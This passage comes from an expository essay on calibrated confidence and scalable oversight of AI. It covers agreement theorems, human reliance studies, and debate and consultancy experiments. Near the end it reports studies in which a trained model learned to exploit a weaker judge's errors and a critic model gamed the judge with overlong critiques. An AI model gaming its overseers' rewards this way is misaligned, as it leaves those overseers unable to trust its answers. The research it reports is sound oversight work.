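With ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees agreement within 10 points on 90% of cases after at most 1,000 rounds. That is too many rounds for an associate, but it is a maximum and doesn't predict the length of a typical exchange. It allows for an initial squared error of 1, which would mean being certain and wrong every time. With the example's initial squared error of 0.09, the same argument gives a maximum of about 90 rounds, and the example took four. However, Aaronson describes slow cases in which ideal Bayesians who repeatedly announce their probabilities need almost 1/ε² bits of communication.

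The number of cases is a more serious obstacle. For a finite series, the bound doubles to 2,000 rounds, and the length of the series must be at least proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is again a billion cases before a constant factor. This condition is far easier to meet than Aaronson's, where the same quantity was an exponent, but nobody will supervise a billion purchases. The theorem is better evidence about which kind of calibration matters than about how much data a real system would need.

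Many overseers would rather recommend an action than give a probability. Collina and colleagues prove a version of their result for this case, in which the parties stop when each estimates that the other's recommendation is nearly as good as its own. The bound on the number of rounds is then about 1/(εδ), or 100.

### When the overseer isn't calibrated

A developer can make the model meet its part of the calibration condition. Collina and colleagues' algorithm takes any existing model and keeps a separate running correction for each round and each range of the overseer's latest forecast. Its guarantee holds however the overseer behaves. But nobody can install such a correction in a human overseer, and the theorem requires both the model and the overseer to be calibrated. A calibrated model's reply improves on the overseer's latest forecast, but an uncalibrated overseer's next reply can undo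 the improvement.

The algorithm can make forecasts less accurate when the overseer is stubborn. After the first round, its forecasts depend only on the overseer's latest forecast and the outcomes of past cases, so the information in the model's first forecast is lost unless the overseer's replies reflect it. Suppose the model opens with 90% or 10% and is right 90% of the time. The overseer is right 82% of the time and always replies 82% or 18%, ignoring the model. The two stop when their forecasts are within 5 points of each other. When the overseer says 18%, the answer is "yes" 18% of the time, so the algorithm moves to 18% and the two agree. The average squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.148.

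Conversation calibration doesn't require the model to contribute anything. A model that opened with the base rate and then repeated whatever a calibrated overseer last said would satisfy the condition in every round while deferring completely to the overseer.

The theorem also assumes that both parties report in good faith. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study models that pursue their own aims. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favors one drug company's products. They prove that competition between such models can serve the doctor nearly as well as one fully aligned model would, under certain conditions. The main one is that some weighted combination of the models' goals approximates the doctor's.

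### Agreement without pooled information

Suppose the folder contains two versions of the mandate, and only one permits the purchase. The model has read both but can't tell which is in force. The associate knows that the newer version is in force but has read neither. Each assigns a 50% probability to the purchase being permitted, so they agree at once, although their combined information would settle the question.

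*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of this example. The agreed forecast can also be confident. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), two parties immediately agree on 10% or 90%, even though their combined information would determine the answer.

*Collaborative Prediction* strengthens conversation calibration to rule out some of these failures. It groups cases by the forecast a party gave and the forecast it was replying to. The party has no "conversation swap regret" if, within each group, no rule in a chosen class that uses only the party's own information would have been more accurate than the party was. A model that echoes the overseer fails this test whenever such a rule could have used the model's information to improve on the echo.

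Even this isn't enough for the mandate example, because neither party's information helps on its own. The paper adds a "weak learning" condition, which requires that whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, a rule using only one party's information does too. Under this condition, once neither party can improve on the agreed forecast alone, no joint rule in the chosen class can either. So ideal Bayesians who reach agreement this way are at least as accurate as the best linear rule based on their combined information, whatever their prior.

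When the weak learning condition fails, exchanging more probabilities won't help. The associate has to tell the model which version is in force.

### Tests with language models

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested whether AI agents with different information do better when they exchange calibrated probabilities. They began with an artificial task called chained parity. In a version with three hidden values, each +1 or −1 at random, the chance of "yes" is

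$$\tfrac12 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

One agent knows b₁ and b₃, and the other knows b₂. Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1:

1. The first agent can't evaluate the last two terms, which average out to zero, and says 70%.
2. The second agent infers from the 70% that b₁ is +1, subtracts 0.15 and says 55%.
3. The first agent infers that b₂ is −1, subtracts 0.10 and says 45%, which is exactly right.

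If the agents exchanged only "yes" or "no", the second would say "yes" whether its probability was 55% or 85%. The first agent would learn nothing from that, and they would settle on "yes". Across all combinations of values, they would settle on the less likely answer a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on a longer version of the task. As predicted, those that exchanged probabilities improved each round, while those that exchanged only answers stalled.

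The inferences in steps 2 and 3 work only if each agent can take the other's number at face value. Shi and colleagues model a distorted report as

$$\hat p_k = \tfrac12 + \kappa\,\big(p_k - \tfrac12\big) + \lambda\,\big(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12\big)$$

Here p_k is the probability the agent should report and p_{k−1} is the other agent's last forecast. A κ above 1 means the agent is overconfident, and λ measures how strongly it anchors on the other's forecast. With κ = 1.2 and λ = 0.4, after a forecast of 70%, an agent that should say 55% says 64%, and one that should say 85% says 100%. The λ term is a slightly odd model of anchoring because it counts the 70% forecast a second time instead of pulling the report towards 70%.

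Anyone who knows κ, λ and the previous forecast can solve for the undistorted probability. A correction fitted to past exchanges with known answers can recover this probability without κ or λ. It still needs the previous forecast as an input, because a 64% forecast corresponds to a different undistorted probability after a 30% forecast than after a 70% one.

The researchers then tested these ideas on 6-by-6 mazes. Each agent's map showed half of the squares, and the pair had to choose every move correctly. In one hard case, a trained network gave 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down. Its partner gave 89% to down, the correct move, and by the fourth round the probability of down was 99%. When the researchers added both overconfidence and anchoring to such networks' reports, the success rate fell sharply. A correction that used both the current report and the previous forecast restored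 it almost completely.

The experiments with off-the-shelf language models used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with 10 attempts at each. Exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves for three of the four models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. A correction fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, compared with uncorrected probabilities.

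Much of that gain may come from the layout of the mazes rather than from conversation. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude fix that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with 50% each for down and right. This did about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds.

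Sending more information didn't help either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full written responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. This is weak evidence against explaining one's reasons in general, because the researchers prompted the models to hurry and capped their reasoning at 2,048 tokens, and all four models were older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol.

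In these experiments, AI models played both the model and the person. Human overseers may be less willing to keep revising a probability, or may give reasons that a maze-solving model wouldn't. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes simulated group discussions whose settings were chosen to best match how often 400 human groups improved. The simulations still overstated consensus when researchers compared them with 100 other human groups. Exchanges between two models may therefore reach agreement more readily than exchanges between a model and a person.

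## How people use a confidence that contradicts them

A model's confidence helps only if the person reading it responds sensibly. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people chose between three diagnoses for a described patient, then heard a scripted recommendation presented as an AI's. They changed their choice in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after contradiction, even though contradiction often justifies a fall. For example, by the Bayes formula, an associate who is 82% sure of one answer and then switches to the answer of a 90% accurate model should be only 66% sure of the new answer. We can't tell from this experiment whether people switched too often, because the recommendation came without a confidence and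 the experiment didn't define a correct diagnosis.

People who are surer of their own answer are less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Switching less when surer is reasonable if surer people are right more often. But the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy only from 37% to 50%, so participants probably kept their own answers too often.

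People also tend to trust a model more when it reports higher confidence. In the data on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people raised their confidence in "yes" more after seeing the classifier's advice when the classifier was more confident in "yes", whatever their initial confidence.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) is a possible exception. In this study, 373 people judged whether written statements were true, with advice from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the advice, the further their judgments were from it, especially when the advice was that someone had lied. But distance is a poor measure of distrust here. On a scale from −50 (lie) to 50 (truth), someone who always answers 0 is 5 points from advice of −5 and 45 points from advice of −45. People could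 have moved further towards the confident advice and still ended up further from it. This wouldn't explain the larger effect for accusations, which may reflect a reluctance to call someone a liar.

### Why sensible trust can fall short

Trusting higher confidence more seems obviously sound, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that it can keep a person from the best decisions even when the model is perfectly calibrated overall. They call a decision rule monotone if raising the person's or the model's confidence in "yes" never changes a "yes" decision to "no". This invented table of 1,000 questions shows the problem:

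| | Model 60% sure of "yes" | Model 80% sure of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer leans "no" | 180 of 300 are "yes" (60%) | 20 of 100 are "yes" (20%) |
| Overseer leans "yes" | 60 of 100 are "yes" (60%) | 460 of 500 are "yes" (92%) |

The model is calibrated, since the answer is "yes" to 240 of the 400 questions where it gives "yes" a 60% chance, and to 480 of the 600 where it gives 80%. The overseer's view is also informative, since the answer is "yes" to 50% of the questions where they lean "no" and 87% of those where they lean "yes".

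To get the most answers right, the overseer should say "no" only when they lean "no" and the model is 80% sure of "yes". This rule isn't monotone, because it accepts the model's "yes" at 60% confidence and rejects it at 80%. The table allows six monotone rules, all of which do worse:

| Decision rule | Right answers |
|---|---|
| "No" only if the overseer leans "no" and the model is 80% sure (not monotone) | 780 |
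| Always "yes", as the model advises | 720 |
| Always follow the overseer's first view | 720 |
| "Yes" only if the overseer leans "yes" and the model is 80% sure | 700 |
| "Yes" if the overseer leans "yes" or the model is 80% sure | 660 |
| "Yes" only if the model is 80% sure | 640 |
| Always "no" | 280 |

The model and the overseer each get 720 right alone, and no monotone way of combining them does any better.

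This could happen in the fund case if the associate's reasons for saying "no" depend on the state of the folder. When the folder is messy, the model is only 60% sure and the associate says "no" mostly out of caution. When the folder looks clean, the associate leans "no" only after hearing something from the administrator that isn't in the folder. The associate's objection is then stronger evidence when the model is more confident.

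Correcting the model's confidence separately for each overseer belief solves the problem. When the overseer leans "no", the model's confidence would be 60% or 20% instead of 60% or 80%. Answering "yes" whenever the confidence is above 50% would then get all 780 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove a positive result. If a model is human-aligned to within α, which roughly means that no reversal between cells exceeds α, then some monotone rule has an average payoff that falls short of the best possible by at most

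$$\alpha\left(L_{\text{missed}} + \tfrac{3}{2}\,L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here L_missed is the loss from deciding "no" when the answer is "yes" (a missed purchase), and L_wrong is the loss from deciding "yes" when the answer is "no" (a forbidden purchase). With perfect human-alignment, the shortfall is zero.

The bound is loose when reversals are large. If both losses equal 1, it is 2.5α. For the 40-point reversal in the table, the bound is 1, the same as getting every question wrong, but the actual shortfall is 0.06. With reversals of at most 2 points, the theorem guarantees that some monotone rule comes within 5 points of the best rule, but not that people will find it.

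The classifier's advice improved people's judgments on all four real tasks, but people with advice beat the classifier alone only at recognizing cities. The measure was the chance that a random "yes" case received higher confidence than a random "no" case. The cities task also had almost no reversals, which fits the theory.

The other tasks fit it less well. The income task had by far the largest reversals, yet people with advice scored 79.9%, nearly matching the classifier's 80.0%. On the paintings task, where reversals were small, they scored 82.0%, compared with the classifier's 86.7%. There were only four tasks, so other differences between them could easily explain the result.

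### The card game

A better test varies alignment while keeping the task the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did this in their card game, where people guessed a card's color after seeing part of the pile and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. The study had 703 participants, who each played 24 rounds; 302 of them only supplied data for recalibration. A correct final guess won a point worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

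Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI and differed only in which cards they saw. The fourth saw the same kind of cards as the misaligned group, but the researchers had corrected the AI's confidence for each of four levels of human confidence:

| Cards shown | AI's confidence | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
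| Biased away from the AI's confidence | Original | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence (misaligned) | Original | 0.20 | 0.0069 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | Recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.0024 |

The best guess was the more common color in the whole pile. Among participants who started with the wrong color, those in the two better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. Among participants who started with the best guess, those in the better-aligned groups ended on it 1 to 2 points less often.

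The theorem accounts for little of this effect, because the best monotone rule was almost equally accurate in every group, according to the appendix of an earlier version of the study. The way the researchers chose the cards suggests another explanation. Suppose the AI's confidence in red is 46% but 60% of the pile is red, so the AI favors the wrong color. The misaligned group sees too many black cards, so its members tend to make the same mistake, and the AI doesn't contradict them. A group with the opposite bias sees too many red cards and tends to start with the right color. Its wrong guesses come mostly from piles where the AI is right and can correct them. The 15-point difference may therefore have more to do with shared errors than with how people read confidence.

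Recalibration gave a much smaller benefit. It reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants matched the best guess about 2 points more often, whether their first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. The researchers calculated the corrections from the known share of red cards instead of from individual outcomes, an advantage most developers lack.

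Expert oversight differs from this game in several ways. The AI and the participants had the same kind of evidence, a proportion of red cards, whereas an associate may know one fact that settles the case. After every round, participants learned which color was drawn, while the associate may never learn the right answer. Participants also had no professional judgment to defend and little to lose.

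The instructions may also have affected how much people deferred. The researchers told participants that the AI had access to the whole pile but that its estimate might contain errors. In fact, its confidence was about as informative as seeing 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that participants saw.

### Learning when to trust the model

With enough experience, people might work out for themselves when to trust a model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly this is possible. They measure regret, the total payoff a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who used the best rule from the start. Let |H| be the number of levels of human belief and |B| the number of confidence values the model uses. Whatever the learning method, there are problems on which its expected regret is at least proportional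 to

$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$$

If the model is perfectly human-aligned, their method's expected regret is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$$

With alignment, each level of human belief has a single cutoff, and "yes" is the better decision whenever the model's confidence is above it. Every outcome at that level helps the learner locate the cutoff. With five levels of belief and 100 confidence values, the learner has to find five cutoffs, whereas without alignment it may have to find the better decision separately for each of the 500 combinations of belief and confidence. Another result removes |H| from the second bound when there are few enough belief levels relative to the number of decisions.

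Alignment helps most when the model's confidence can take many different values. With 100 values, the second bound is about a third of the first across 10,000 decisions, ignoring constant factors. With 10 values, the two bounds are almost equal.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran their method on the data from the card game and the four tasks. In every case except the income task, it had lower regret than learning each cell separately. It worked even on the misaligned card group, because it only requires the chance of "yes" to rise with the model's confidence within each level of human belief.

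These results are about algorithms, and people may learn differently. They also assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. An associate who refuses a purchase may never hear whether the mandate would have allowed it.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn to use an AI's confidence to judge whether it is right. The 200 participants made this judgment over 50 rounds, with immediate feedback. The AI's confidence was their only cue, because the visual task they were supposedly checking had no right answer. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten.

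People found the task much harder when higher confidence meant that the AI was less likely to be right. In that condition, their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. In the invented table above, higher confidence means the AI is less likely to be right only when the overseer leans "no", and that pattern would probably be even harder to notice.

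### Exaggerating the model's confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence could help them. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the same four tasks. The advice was labeled as coming from an AI but was the average of other people's answers, and it was fairly well calibrated. The researchers modeled how people respond to advice, then used the model to choose how much to raise the displayed confidence, without changing the recommended answer.

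People who saw the exaggerated confidence generally ended up more accurate than those who saw the original. In a follow-up with British participants, the difference was 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

The American participants also gained more on paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than on the other tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. Part of the reason is that exaggeration encourages people to switch to the advice, which helps more when switching is usually right. By the earlier Bayes formula, if errors were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements about paintings but only 60% of those about incomes. Exaggeration would do harm if the overseer were more accurate than the model.

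Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their method could mislead users and called it unsuitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, and their participants never found out which answers were right. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, so the benefit of exaggeration might fade once people see outcomes.

### Understating it to teach people

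The opposite distortion can help people judge their own certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practiced 100 times with the right answers, then 100 times with predictions from a 94% accurate image classifier, and then took a test without either.

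The researchers had trained the classifier on people's probability judgments, which made its original probabilities too cautious for its accuracy. One group saw these cautious probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose from roughly 70% by about 3 percentage points in all three groups.

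At the start, participants gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90% on almost half of the images, far too often for people with 70% accuracy. The well-calibrated display was that extreme on more than 80% of images, which suited the classifier but would have been overconfident for participants to copy. The cautious display made people less extreme overall, but they showed no sign of having learned which cells were harder to classify. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence similarly moved towards an AI's and stayed there after the AI was gone. This shift worsened calibration for most people in that study.

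The cautious display worked because these novices were overconfident, so it could make underconfident people perform worse. The experiment covered only one task and one session, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other judgments.

### Choosing what the number is for

Developers may want a displayed confidence to describe the model accurately, improve the decision at hand or train the person, and these goals can require different numbers. Suppose a model is right in 66% of its disagreements with an associate. Displaying 66% would be accurate. If associates keep their own answers too often, displaying 80% might lead to more right decisions. If they are overconfident, displaying a lower number might train them to be more cautious, but it could also make them less willing to follow a model that is usually right.

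Each goal also needs its own test. A developer can check the description against reference answers, the decision by scoring people's final answers, and the training by testing people later without the model.

Written explanations can improve people's decisions more than probabilities do. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. People who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities got 47.0%. People who saw an expert's written explanation instead of the probabilities got 55.5% right, and those who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. However, the researchers chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on exactly 60% of them, which may have made its probabilities less trustworthy than usual.

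*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that developers should keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any adjustment. This is especially important for oversight, because an associate who doesn't know that the software has raised 66% to 80% has less reason to investigate a disagreement. The associate was right in a third of those disagreements.

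## Reading scalable oversight experiments by the overseer's first belief

Experiments on scalable oversight usually report how often people reach the right answer with a model's help. That figure depends on how often the model is right, how often it contradicts the person, and how well the person judges whether the model is right when they disagree. Only the last is skill at oversight, and measuring it requires a record of what the person believed before the model answered.

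### What each design tests

In sandwiching, non-experts get help from a more capable model. The model gives its own answer, so disagreements arise much as they would in ordinary use.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. On every question, one debater supports the judge's first belief and the other attacks it, so debate tests whether arguments correct people's wrong beliefs without changing their right ones. It doesn't test whether people would resist an answer they knew the model favored.

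In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Researchers often assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

Assigning a consultant its side at random changes how often it is right when it contradicts the overseer. A random side is right half the time, so by the earlier Bayes formula, a consultant who contradicts an overseer with accuracy a is right with probability 1 − a on two-choice questions. If the overseer is 60% accurate, the consultant is right in only 40% of their disagreements, however much the model knows. A capable model that chose its own side might be right in most of its disagreements with the same overseer.

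The wrong arguments may differ too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, with an AI judge, models argue more persuasively for what they believe. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges did worse against a wrong consultant that had chosen its side than against one that had been assigned its side. They suggest that a model chooses wrongly mainly on harder questions.

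### Two overseers with the same score

Suppose an overseer's first answers to 100 two-choice questions are right on 60. The model is right on 52 of those 60 and on 28 of the other 40, so its accuracy is 80%. A deferring overseer adopts every answer the model gives. A selective one keeps the answers they share with the model, resists 6 of its 8 wrong contradictions and accepts 22 of its 28 right ones:

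| First answer | Model's answer | Questions | Deferring overseer right | Selective overseer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both overseers improve from 60 to 80, and a study that reported only final accuracy couldn't tell them apart. Let W be the number of wrong contradictions, R the number of right ones, r the share of wrong ones the overseer resists, and s the share of right ones the overseer accepts. The selective overseer's advantage over deference is

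$$rW - (1-s)R$$

which here is 6 − 6 = 0. Now suppose the model becomes less reliable and is right on only 40 of the 60 questions and 20 of the other 40. Deference scores 60. With the same r and s, the selective overseer gets the 40 shared right answers, resists 15 of 20 wrong contradictions and accepts about 16 of 20 right ones, for a score of 71. If the model improved to 57 of the 60 and 34 of the other 40, deference would score 91 and the selective overseer about 86. At these rates, selectivity pays whenever the model is right in fewer than 78% of disagreements.

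The case where the model gets worse matters most for safety, because people supervise a model partly in case it is less reliable than they think. The calculation assumes r stays the same, which would be optimistic if the model got better at defending wrong answers.

### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a benchmark built on stories of about 5,000 words. They had only five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough to read the story. With the assistant, their accuracy on both tasks was about 10 percentage points higher than the model's alone, and up to 36 points higher than their own without help.

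The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per task. The researchers dropped one person from each task who had outscored the model without help, because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations and suggest that people beat the model by answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people caught the model's errors. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

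This strategy can get more answers right than the model even if the overseer checks nothing. In the 100-question example, if the overseer is certain of 30 answers and right on all of them, while the model is wrong on 6 of those 30, then keeping the 30 and deferring on the other 70 gives 86 right answers, compared with the model's 80. If the model improves until it also gets those 30 right, the strategy gives the same answers as always deferring, no matter how many of the other 70 the model still gets wrong.

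The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't cover QuALITY, where participants couldn't have known the answers in advance and conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy. People may have done something more useful there, such as drawing out relevant parts of the story.

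Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. A group that also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

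In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. After weeks of work, the group with suggestions was right on 73% of the questions and the other group on 74%. They would have been right on 75% if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

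Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong, though it rose less on those than on the others. An ideal reasoner would show the opposite pattern on wrong answers. If e is what the research turns up, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(e \mid \text{answer right})}{P(e \mid \text{answer wrong})}\;\middle|\;\text{answer wrong}\right] \le 0$$

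so research should on average lower the log-odds of a wrong answer, or leave them unchanged if it is uninformative. Several participants explained that they had grown more confident because they found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. That is good evidence only if the research would probably have exposed a mistake, and experts thought that just 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on these 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

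There were only twelve questions, so a few with misleading search results could account for much of the rise. The experiments also tested only simple kinds of help, with models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about scalable oversight in general.

### Judges with strong prior views

People who already have an opinion provide a harder test. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Each judge recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant arguing a randomly assigned side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

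Unusually, they also report the consultancy results by the judge's first answer:

| First answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The consultant was right in 83 of the 223 disagreements, or 37%, as the formula for random sides predicts. Judges switched to the consultant's answer in 75% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 51% of those where it was wrong. Judges who switched were therefore right 47% of the time, while those who kept their first answer were right 77% of the time.

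Those two figures depend on the model's side being assigned at random. In the 100-question example, where the model is right in 78% of disagreements, judges with the same acceptance rates would be right 84% of the time after switching and 36% after holding out. A judge whose confidence was perfectly calibrated in the experiment would be badly miscalibrated with a model that chose its own side. Applying the table's four rates to the example gives a score of about 74, compared with 80 for deferring to the model. Real judges might adjust if they learned that the model was usually right, so this is only a rough projection.

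The two groups also differed in ways the averages don't show. Mainstream judges resisted 40% of the wrong contradictions, and skeptics resisted 61%. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points among skeptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Accuracy on specific claims rose from 41% to 58% after debate and fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy. The low starting point somewhat exaggerates the benefit of debate, because random guessing would also have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. The 9-point difference in final scores could easily be chance, with about 90 people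 in one group and 80 in the other.

Carro and colleagues also used AI judges, which they instructed to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed after debate, from 52% to 51%. However, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones, so debate mostly reinforced what the judge already favored. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs instead rose from 4% to 20%. An instructed belief may affect a model's judgments quite differently from a sincere one, since the model could treat it as a role to play.

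### How well calibrated judges are

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), people acted as both the debaters and the judges on QuALITY questions, and only the debaters could read the story. After debates, judges were right 84% of the time, and their final probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. After consultancies, the figures were 74% and 0.17. Judges who reported at least 95% confidence after a debate were still overconfident, since they were right 88% of the time.

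The judges' scores rewarded honest probabilities, which makes these figures more trustworthy than most. But in 91% of the debates the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%, so the result is good evidence about judges who start with almost no belief either way, but little evidence about judges who start out wrong.

Rahman and colleagues' judges had strong beliefs. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for anyone who always reports 50%. These scores are hard to take literally because some judges reported less than 40% confidence in the answer they had just picked from two options, so they evidently weren't using the scale as a probability.

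In Carro and colleagues' experiments, confidence after debate helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Of all the judgments they pooled, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. If people meant their confidence ratings as probabilities, they were overconfident by at least 10 points on those high-confidence judgments.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that accuracy and Brier scores varied more across its 21 human judges in consultancy than in debate, because judges responded very differently to consultants who argued for the wrong answer. A calibration figure pooled across judges could therefore describe an individual overseer poorly.

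### When the model chooses its side

Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, is closer to how people use models. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the questions where it had no source text that the judge couldn't see. Weaker AI judges found it about as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second model argued against the choice, judges rejected more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

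Overall accuracy gives little weight to catching the model's errors when the model is usually right. If the model is right 84% of the time, a one-point drop in the judge's accuracy on the model's right choices cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. The trade may still be worthwhile if the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

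*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the first model's answers to programming and visual logic problems. Debate outperformed open consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, AI judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Because the experiment covered only five pairs, this account of when debate works is only a plausible hypothesis.

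Training can also change how many wrong answers a judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers even though their accuracy eventually fell, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the trained model's peak accuracy was about 2 points higher. In terms of the 100-question example, training without a critic lowered r.

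The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Another way to use human judgment is to give people only the cases where the model is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind, which calls oversight with AI help "amplified oversight". The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI rater researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

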